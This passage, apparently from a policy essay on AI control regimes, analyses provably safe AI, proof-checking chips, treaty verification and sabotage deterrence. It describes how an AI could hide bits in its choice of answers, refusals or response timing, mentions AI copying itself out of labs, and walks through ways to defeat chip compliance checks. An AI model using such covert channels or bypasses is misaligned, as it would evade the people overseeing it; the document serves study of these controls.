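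A system can also use the model and the explicit software together. A new collision-avoidance system for aircraft relies on a table of correct responses that is too large for current onboard computers. A neural network can compress the table but makes some mistakes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies a design that keeps the network and adds a small table of every input it is known to get wrong. A better network needs a smaller table, and a large enough table can make even a very poor network safe. This directly answers Hatfield-Dodds's competitiveness objection, but only where engineers can list the inputs and know the right response to each, and no such list exists for the questions people ask a chatbot.

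### Answer or decline

A model that searches for answers still chooses which acceptable answer to give, and it could use this choice to cause harm. Suppose a factory manager asks an AI for a work schedule, and 1,023 schedules meet the specification. The AI can return any of them or decline, so it has 1,024 options. Its choice can therefore send 10 bits of information to an accomplice who reads the schedule, even though every schedule is safe according to the specification.

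Ammann proposes closing this channel by requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The factory could ask for the cheapest schedule, with ties broken alphabetically. The AI can then either give that schedule or decline, which limits its influence to one bit. This doesn't limit how long or useful the answer can be, because the problem alone determines its content.

By choosing whether to refuse each question, a model could send one bit per answer, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 questions, which is enough for a message of about 125 characters. One commenter on Ammann's post points out that a model could also send information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. Releasing every answer after the same fixed delay would close the timing channel, but users would wait as long for an easy answer as for a hard one.

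The bigger burden is the extra proof. The AI can show that a schedule meets its deadlines by examining that schedule alone, but to show that it is the cheapest, the AI has to rule out all the others, and 20 jobs can be put in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Some problems have a short proof that nothing cheaper exists, but for others the AI might never find one and would have to decline. A defector would accept a very good schedule without that proof. Ammann therefore allows a weaker version that limits the information in the AI's choice. A limit of 10 bits would let the factory accept any of the 1,023 schedules.

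Neither version helps with work that has no correct answer. A company that wants a persuasive speech or a popular film would have to define "best" precisely before an AI could prove that its answer was the only one.

### How much valuable work is left?

Ammann presents the method as a way to control AI within a limited range of capability. The range starts just beyond systems that could greatly help a malicious person cause large-scale harm, and stops short of systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. An AI in this range might manipulate the people who talk to it, copy itself out of its developer's computers, or do its own research. The aim is to contain such an AI and still get useful results from it, without changing its goals.

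The upper limit makes sense because a world model based on known physics cannot rule out effects that depend on unknown physics. But it also means verified AI cannot keep up indefinitely. If a defector's AI passed the limit, members would have no verified equivalent and would have to extend the method or win by some other means.

Ammann says the method suits fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate. Her examples include power grids, supply chains, and research and development. It is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do. Each application would be narrow, but she argues that a good process for producing many of them could cover a wide range of work.

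Wei Dai asked in a comment whether the strategy-stealing assumption would be too hard to make true. For a verified-only regime, that depends largely on how much work verification can cover. One critic of Ammann's post asked what share of economically valuable work has answers that people could formally verify as correct and unique, but nobody in the discussion gave an estimate.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) come closest to offering a framework for such an estimate in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They define the "verifiable share" of AI work as the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than a person and that a person can afford to check. In their model, the cost of checking equals an expert's wage multiplied by the time mistakes take to show up, divided by the expert's experience. A compiler reports some programming errors within milliseconds, whereas a bad start-up investment may take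 years to show. They expect AI's abilities to outgrow people's capacity to check its work, but they don't estimate the verifiable share.

Catalini and colleagues are writing about human checking. Formal proof is more favorable to the regime, because once people have written a specification, a machine can check any number of answers against it without using more of their time. Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two may have the same blind spots. A small proof checker avoids this problem, but the problem remains if an AI drafts the specification.

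Even without an estimate, a simple calculation shows how much the share matters. Suppose AI works *k* times as fast as people, but members may use it only for a share *s* of their work and do the rest at human speed. A job that takes people one year then takes members (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* years. If every part of the job is necessary, members are faster than people by the following factors:

| Share of work that verified AI can do | If AI is 10 times as fast as people | If AI is 100 times as fast as people |
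| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100%, as for an unrestricted rival | 10 | 100 |

Better AI widens the gap. If members can use AI for 90% of the work, an unrestricted rival is about twice as fast as they are when AI is 10 times as fast as people, and about 11 times as fast when AI is 100 times as fast. This is because the 10% that people still have to do ends up taking most of the members' time.

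The table is too pessimistic in one respect. The rule applies only above some level of capability or risk, so members can use weaker AI for the work that verified AI can't do. If the best AI is 100 times as fast as people and weaker AI is five times as fast, members with a 50% share would be 9.5 times as fast as people instead of twice as fast. Countries can also specialise in what verified AI does well and buy other things from abroad. This works for films and advertising but badly for weapons, because countries don't want to buy them from a rival they are preparing to fight.

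In a reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds makes the related complaint that advocates describe the method as suited to closed, well-understood fields when discussing its feasibility, but as necessary for near-future AI in general when arguing for its importance. The same reply calls the approach "vaporware", a product announced but never delivered. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries and DeepMind's proofs about Signal have since made that charge hard to defend for software. It still has some force for physical systems, because demonstrations such as Rafy's 14-junction grid are far smaller than the systems that run an economy.

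### What checking does to speed

Suppose an AI takes a minute to design a machine part and another minute to prove that the part is safe. If one computer does both, it produces half as many parts as a rival that skips the proof. If a second computer does the proofs, defenders can produce as many parts as the rival, but each part is ready a minute later. So in most markets and much research, defenders can make up for slow verification by spending more on computers. They cannot do this where a minute's delay matters, as in share trading, missile defence or a fast-moving cyberattack.

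In those fields, designers can reduce the delay by proving less at a time. Ammann quotes a critic who says that guarantees may be possible only over short periods, and replies that short periods can be enough. For example, a self-driving car that travels at 30 metres a second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 5 seconds and 75 metres to stop. If it chooses a new command every tenth of a second, each check only has to show that the car could still stop within the clear road ahead after travelling another 3 metres, not that the whole journey is safe. If the check fails or takes too long, the car carries out the stopping plan it already has.

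This car must slow down in fog when it can see less than 78 metres ahead. A rival that assumes the road beyond is clear can keep going at full speed and will usually arrive first. Verification therefore puts a careful competitor at the greatest disadvantage when a gamble usually succeeds, because only a reckless rival can take it.

The fallback can also become a weakness when an opponent knows about it. If a verified drone must turn away whenever it cannot prove that it will avoid a collision, an enemy can clear a path by flying straight at it. Designers could write a less cautious specification for wartime, since an army might reasonably accept the loss of a drone. But that changes what "safe" means, and a commander under pressure will want to keep loosening the specification. A cautious fallback is much less of a handicap for a power grid, which does not face an oncoming opponent.

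Verification also affects how quickly members can adopt new models. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, building on Kurt Gödel's logic, that it says supports a shift to continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. Updates are awkward for a regime that verifies neural networks, because each one would need a new proof. If the regime verifies outputs instead, members can replace the model without changing the gatekeeper, so they can use a better model as soon as their rivals can.

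### Can a lead pay for the restriction?

Members who started ahead could keep pace even if they were somewhat less efficient. In *Racing through a minefield*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), who writes about the risks of advanced AI, examines what a careful developer should do with a lead. He describes the "deployment problem", in which a developer may cause a catastrophe by moving too fast or let someone less careful get ahead by moving too slowly. He thinks the situation would be "nerve-wracking" even if making AI safe took only about 10% more effort, because so many developers could decide to skip that effort.

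Karnofsky (2022), in *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, imagines a company called Magma that expects to build transformative AI within a year. It has between six months and two years before others are likely to deploy anything comparable. He wants Magma to quickly deploy any systems it is confident are both powerful and safe. They could find and patch security flaws, watch for signs of dangerous AI, and help research how to make more advanced systems safe. They would also compete with dangerous systems for customers, making it harder for those systems or their developers to earn money.

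Karnofsky hopes for a feedback loop in which governments and companies prefer Magma's systems because they regard them as safe, the extra resources help Magma build better ones, and careful developers stay ahead. A proof certificate could help convince governments and companies that a system is safe. But Karnofsky assumes that Magma can use its safe systems for almost anything, while a verified-only developer could use its systems only where it has a specification.

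The lead needed to offset a restriction on AI depends on how fast AI improves. If the usefulness of the best AI doubles every six months, a restriction that halves usefulness cancels a six-month lead, and one that cuts it to a tenth cancels a lead of about 20 months. Leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by roughly four to seven months in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. If the gap is similar in other areas, then at that rate of improvement members could give up between about 37% and 55% of their AI's usefulness and still match someone using a downloaded model. Members would have no such lead over a rival state with its own frontier AI.

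A lead also shrinks if the restriction slows research. A 12-month lead would last ten years if members advanced at 90% of their rival's speed, but only two years at half the speed. How much the restriction slows research depends largely on whether it covers AI that developers use internally. If they may use unverified models for their own research, the restriction makes their products less useful but does not slow their progress much. However, the most capable and least understood models would then be running inside the companies with no guarantee, and an accident there could be as bad as one after release.

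Karnofsky lists several ways his hopes could fail. Safety methods might stop working as AI becomes more advanced, or less careful developers might invest more and pull ahead. The offence-defence balance might also favour attackers so heavily that dangerous systems cause a catastrophe even when safe ones have several times their resources. In that case, he thinks governments may have to suppress dangerous AI projects around the world, by force if necessary.

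He also suggests a less drastic way to use the lead, by offering the best safe AI only to states that let inspectors monitor their AI projects and shut down dangerous ones. The offer would be most attractive while members are well ahead, because a state with equally good AI would gain little by accepting.

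## How close to universal could compliance come?

An offer like Karnofsky's can win over only governments that want what the members have. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building the rule into the chips that AI runs on, so that it binds even people who never agreed to it. If this worked, the number of defectors would depend much more on who can get chips without the rule than on who is willing to sign a treaty.

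### Chips that refuse to run unproved code

Tegmark and Omohundro want governments to require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that the hardware runs only code carrying a proof of compliance. They compare this to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy a regulator before selling a drug, except that the hardware would enforce the rule automatically. Tegmark makes a similar comparison in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

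A chip that cannot run a program constrains its owner even where nobody enforces a law against running it. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A rule imposed on a few such companies would therefore reach buyers in countries whose governments had refused to join.

Suppose a criminal gang downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and loads it onto one of these chips. The chip won't run the program because it has no proof attached. The gang then attaches a genuine proof copied from an approved program. The chip checks each line of the proof against the code it has been given, and the check fails at a step about an instruction the code doesn't contain. Finally, the gang loads the approved program and tries to swap in its own code after the check. This also fails if the chip has computed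 a fingerprint of the approved code, a short number that changes if any part of the code does, and runs only code that matches it.

The gang would do better to leave the approved code alone. A language model is mostly billions of numbers that a fairly short program multiplies together. The approved program might be a multiplication program with a proof that it never crashes or writes outside its own memory. If the gang feeds it the numbers from the stripped model, the proof still holds and the chip runs the model. To prevent this, the specification would have to cover the numbers too, which means proving something about a large neural network, and nobody can currently do that.

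Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful verified systems will generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks. AI would work out what a trained network has learned and rewrite it as code, which is easier to verify. In the talk, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which a network learned to add binary numbers. An automated method turned what it had learned into a Python program, and the researchers proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. Until the method works for something like a language model, a chip that required proofs about everything it ran would block nearly all the AI that people buy such chips for.

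Chips could enforce a weaker rule sooner by requiring permission instead of a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro describe chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens, which a regulator would issue to approved projects. If each token expired after an hour, a stolen chip would stop working within an hour. But the tokens would show only that a regulator had approved the project. They would also have to be tied to a fingerprint of the model's weights, or an approved project could run a different model from the one it declared.

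### Who could still run unrestricted AI

A rule about new chips doesn't affect the ones people already own. Suppose the total computing power of the world's AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, and every chip sold from now on has the check. Unchecked chips would provide 40% of the total computing power after one year and about 6% after three. But a defector needs only enough chips to run a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits in the memory of sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. Old chips would also become more useful as developers found ways to get the same performance from less computing.

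Regulators would also have to decide which hardware is powerful enough to need the check. If they exempted gaming computers, a patient user could link many of them together, but with no exemptions they would have to regulate every laptop and phone.

A state with its own chip factories could leave the check out of its chips. China already makes AI chips, and it would have another reason to make more if every foreign chip came with a lock that foreigners controlled. The United States would be just as reluctant to depend on a lock that China controlled.

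Finally, some people could tamper with the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that hides a tiny capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. Someone at the factory would have to plant the capacitor, but an owner with a good laboratory could attack a finished chip directly. If each chip costs $30,000 and attempts to remove the check ruin half of them, an attacker who wants 16 working chips must buy 32 and spend an extra $480,000. That would deter a hobbyist and many criminals, but it probably wouldn't deter a government.

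So locked chips would mainly reduce the number of small defectors. How much this helps depends on how dangerous small defectors are. Suppose there are 100 small groups and two hostile states, each making two serious attempts a year. An attempt by a state has a one in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. The yearly risk would be roughly as follows:

| Measure | If a small group's attempt succeeds one time in 100,000 | If it succeeds one time in 1,000 |
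| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.1% | 21% |
| Locked chips stop 90 of the small groups | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| An agreement brings in both states | 0.2% | 18% |

If states are far more dangerous than anyone else, an agreement between a few governments would address nearly all of the risk, but locked chips matter more if AI makes it easy for small groups to build biological weapons.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

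Andrew Dickson, the critic who raised the Mars rover objection, asks how anyone could know that the machine they are using is the one a proof describes. A buyer of a DNA synthesiser with a proof of safety cannot see whether its circuits match the design, or whether the factory added a back door. The user of an online chatbot cannot see the machine at all. Dickson concludes that any such proof would need continuous, intensive inspection of hardware and source code. AI companies would probably refuse this, and it would give outsiders a chance to steal what they were inspecting.

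Ammann's answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on the same cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware that would let rivals trust each other's certificates. Suppose the factory puts a different secret key in each chip and publishes a matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip takes a fingerprint of the program it is running, signs the fingerprint and the number with its secret key, and returns the result. The inspector checks the signature with the public key, then compares the fingerprint with that of the program in the proof. The owner cannot replay an old response because the random number is new each time.

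This would deal with Dickson's chatbot example if the secret key stays secret and the factory built the chip as designed. Inspectors could check that chips were built as designed by examining a random sample under a microscope, which usually destroys the chips. If 1% of the chips in a data centre had been altered, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. But if the owner had altered only sixteen chips out of 100,000, the same sample would include one less than 5% of the time. Sampling can therefore detect large-scale cheating, but would probably miss a defector who needs only enough chips to run one model.

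The method also provides no information about undeclared chips. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann treats as unsolved the wider problem of how to give people who did not produce a proof good reason to think that it is about the system in question "and not some other system". Ammann thinks zero-knowledge proofs and research on securing supply chains could help but will take more work to adapt.

### What inspectors can count

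Governments have verified nuclear agreements for decades, and inspectors have had physical things to count. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each conduct up to 18 inspections a year, and inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of nuclear material in civilian plants. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

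Nuclear accounting is far from perfect. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, enough for ten bombs could be missing. But a thief would still have to carry the metal past radiation detectors and turn it into a weapon, and the plant would have less of it afterwards. AI differs in most of these respects:

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
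| Scarce ingredient | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips |
| Needed to make the first one | A reactor or enrichment plant | Tens of thousands of chips |
| Needed for another | The same amount of material again | A copy of a file, and perhaps sixteen chips to run it |
| Visible from outside | Large plants, missile silos, test explosions | Large data centres and their power lines |
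| Difference between permitted and forbidden use | Often measurable, such as how enriched the uranium is | Mostly in the software |

Inspectors could monitor the training of new frontier models much more easily than the use of existing ones. A data centre with 100,000 chips may draw more than 100 megawatts and would be hard to hide from satellites. Sixteen chips might draw less than 20 kilowatts and fit in a cupboard. If inspectors failed to account for 1% of a million chips, the missing 10,000 could run 625 copies of a model that needs sixteen chips.

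Many treaty proposals concentrate on training for this reason. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty with a computing threshold, above which developers would need rigorous oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Such a treaty could limit how many organisations create dangerous models, but the threshold no longer helps once somebody copies one. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, the model's weights leaked within a week, according to Tegmark and Omohundro.

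Biological weapons may be a better comparison for the use of AI. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that banned them but secretly kept a very large programme. The treaty had no inspectors, and the work could pass for ordinary medical research. Western governments learned the programme's full scale only after Soviet scientists began defecting in 1989. Employees of an AI project might also report a secret violation, but this would matter most for large projects, since a person running a downloaded model at home has no colleagues who could report them.

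### Agreements between companies

Voluntary agreements might bring in some frontier developers without inspections, since only a few companies are at the frontier and many are in the same country. But competition law may discourage such agreements. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that companies worry about antitrust scrutiny even when working together would clearly be beneficial. If several companies agreed not to sell AI that lacked a guarantee, regulators might see them as a cartel restricting output.

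Until 2024, US regulators had joint guidelines that recognised the benefits of some collaboration between competitors. That year, Anthropic asked for new guidance on what AI companies may do together for safety. Felstead recommends such guidance and legislation modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing. This obstacle looks fairly easy to remove, because one government can do it without anyone else's consent. But removing it would help only companies that already want to cooperate.

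### What governments agreed in 2026

The US government came closer to controlling AI releases in 2026 than its official policy suggests. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that a June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

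This is good evidence that the United States can make its own companies comply, since the government took two finished products off the market for nearly three weeks. But it is poor evidence that the government would enforce a verified-only rule, because the framework gives officials early access to a model and does not require a proof. Thirty days is also little time to produce a proof, since DeepMind's agents needed four weeks to prove four properties of part of Signal's code.

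Outsiders cannot judge how well the framework works either. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials would not release details. A foreign government deciding whether to restrain its own companies would want to know what American companies have to do, and a secret framework gives it little reassurance.

Talks between the United States and China went less far. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave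 no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included it, according to Voice of America (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). Without a text, the two governments could sincerely disagree about what they had promised. Even a written agreement would be hard to check, because a record that an officer approved a strike does not show whether the officer thought about it or just accepted the AI's recommendation.

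The incident channel may be the most useful result. If an AI escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation could stop the victim from treating an accident as an act of war. The channel might also be a step towards limits on AI, but such steps can take years. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreement limiting strategic weapons in 1972. A nine-year wait would be far longer than the few months that open-weight models have been taking to catch up.

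### ARIA gives up on a timely consensus

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme began with a plan to make cooperation rational. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple hoped to create a worldwide scientific consensus that people could get useful work from frontier AI while using it only in systems with quantitative safety guarantees. One use of these systems would be to defend humanity against rogue AI until AI could safely be released without these restrictions. Dalrymple thought this period would have to last less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of unrestricted AI's economic value.

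The thesis supports this with a two-player game in which each side chooses safe or mainstream AI. An accident is worth 0, and winning the race with mainstream AI that works is worth 1. Dalrymple sets the chance of an accident with mainstream AI at 50%, as the least confident estimate. A player that chooses mainstream AI while its rival complies almost always wins the race, so its expected payoff is about 0.5.

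A player that complies gets a fraction *α*₀ of the economic value for *T* years and the full value after that. If it values each year's income 5.33% less than the previous year's (the US interest rate at the time), complying is worth about *α*₀ + (1 − *α*₀)/1.0533ᵀ when both players do it and the safe systems work. Dalrymple compares three cases:

| Case | Years of restriction (*T*) | Share of value meanwhile (*α*₀) | Value of complying |
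| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 0.23 |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 0.54 |
| What would be true after a successful programme | 10 | 17% | 0.66 |

Given the beliefs of 2024, each player would defect even if it knew its rival would comply, because 0.5 is more than 0.23. After a successful programme, each would rather comply if its rival did, so the players would be in an assurance game. The programme could therefore make cooperation possible without threats, by showing that the safe route is shorter and more profitable than people think.

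This is a clever plan, but it depends on players being willing to wait a decade. If they discounted the future at 20% a year, complying would be worth only about 0.30 even in the most favourable case, and they would defect. Rapid progress in AI has a similar effect, because each year of restriction then means giving up more. The game also has only two players, so it leaves out everyone who might download a model. Dalrymple did want to work with other countries, but mainly those whose researchers are exempt from a UK security check, which include the United States and Japan but not China.

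ARIA began to change the plan in November 2025. In ARIA's interview that month, Dalrymple attributed the change to the speed of AI progress, saying that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. The programme had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for its tools, but Dalrymple now expected many of the needed abilities to arrive anyway. He thought ARIA would probably reject every applicant, so ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. It later moved the £18 million set aside for this work into the tools themselves.

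The programme then cancelled a planned funding round for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's web page lists eight new projects with £22 million between them. They aim to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents.

By May 2026 Ammann had taken over from Dalrymple as director, and the new thesis added a political reason to concentrate on society's resilience: a timely international consensus had become "less likely". Resilience had already been a goal in 2024, but Dalrymple had expected it to grow while the leading players held back, and now it would have to grow without that restraint.

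Ammann's judgement is about what is feasible, and is not evidence that society can manage without universal compliance. If consensus is out of reach, it makes sense to build defences, but they may still be inadequate. In the tolerance model, a failed consensus means more defectors, so defences have to improve just to keep the risk the same.

The programme's results cannot settle the question yet either. It runs until the end of 2027, and its new projects are all about cybersecurity, so even complete success would leave biological attacks and deception for others to address. But ARIA's change does show that people with a strong reason to hope for consensus, and money to spend on it, stopped expecting it to come in time.

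### Stopping a defector

If not everyone will comply voluntarily, members could try to stop the defectors they detect. A government can fine a company in its own country or take its product off the market, as the United States did with Anthropic's models. It can cut off a foreign company's access to chips, cloud computing and banks. These measures work slowly against a large state, which can find other suppliers or endure the losses.

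In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter each other by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They might begin with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues think data centres are so vulnerable that major powers are already in roughly this situation. They want states to make it more stable by agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses, and by building data centres away from cities.

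Sabotage can deter even if it is not certain to succeed. In the two-developer game with *L* at 40, a developer whose rival complies gets 6 by defecting and 5 by complying. If sabotage would leave the developer with nothing, complying is better when the chance of successful sabotage is above one in six. But rivals have to detect the project first. If they have a 30% chance of detecting it in time and a 50% chance of then disabling it, the chance of successful sabotage is 15%, which is slightly too low to deter.

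Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, doubt that states could see each other's AI progress clearly enough or rely on sabotage to stop it. States have often misjudged rival weapons programmes. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than most US intelligence analysts expected. An AI project could be even harder to judge, since the decisive advance might be a better training method that looks no different from outside.

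Sabotage also tends to delay a determined state without stopping it. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. A year's delay could still help if defenders used it to install verified software, but they would have to expect the state to try again.

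Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, question the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. A state that threatens nuclear retaliation hopes never to act, and acts only after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state that relies on MAIM has to strike first, on uncertain intelligence about a rival's plans. If it is wrong, it may start the war it was trying to prevent. The target may also hide its data centres underground or spread them out, which makes later sabotage and inspection harder.

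Members of a verified-only regime might themselves become targets of sabotage. A certificate could convince a rival that the members' AI will not cause an accident, but the rival may be more afraid that the AI will work and give its owners control of the world economy. To avoid sabotage, members would probably have to offer a share of the benefits as well as proof of safety.

Hardening also protects defectors. ARIA makes its tools openly available by default, and anyone can install a proven firewall. If verified software eventually kept hackers out of power stations, it could keep them out of a defector's data centre too. That would remove the covert and less violent options, so a government that wanted to stop the defector's project might have to choose between bombing it and letting it continue. Members could keep the best defences to themselves, but then other countries' hospitals and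 water plants would be less safe, and attackers could use those as a way in.

Deterrence by sabotage works only on an actor with something large and visible to lose. It might restrain a state with a billion-dollar data centre, but the regime's members would have no target to sabotage if the defector were a small group with sixteen chips.
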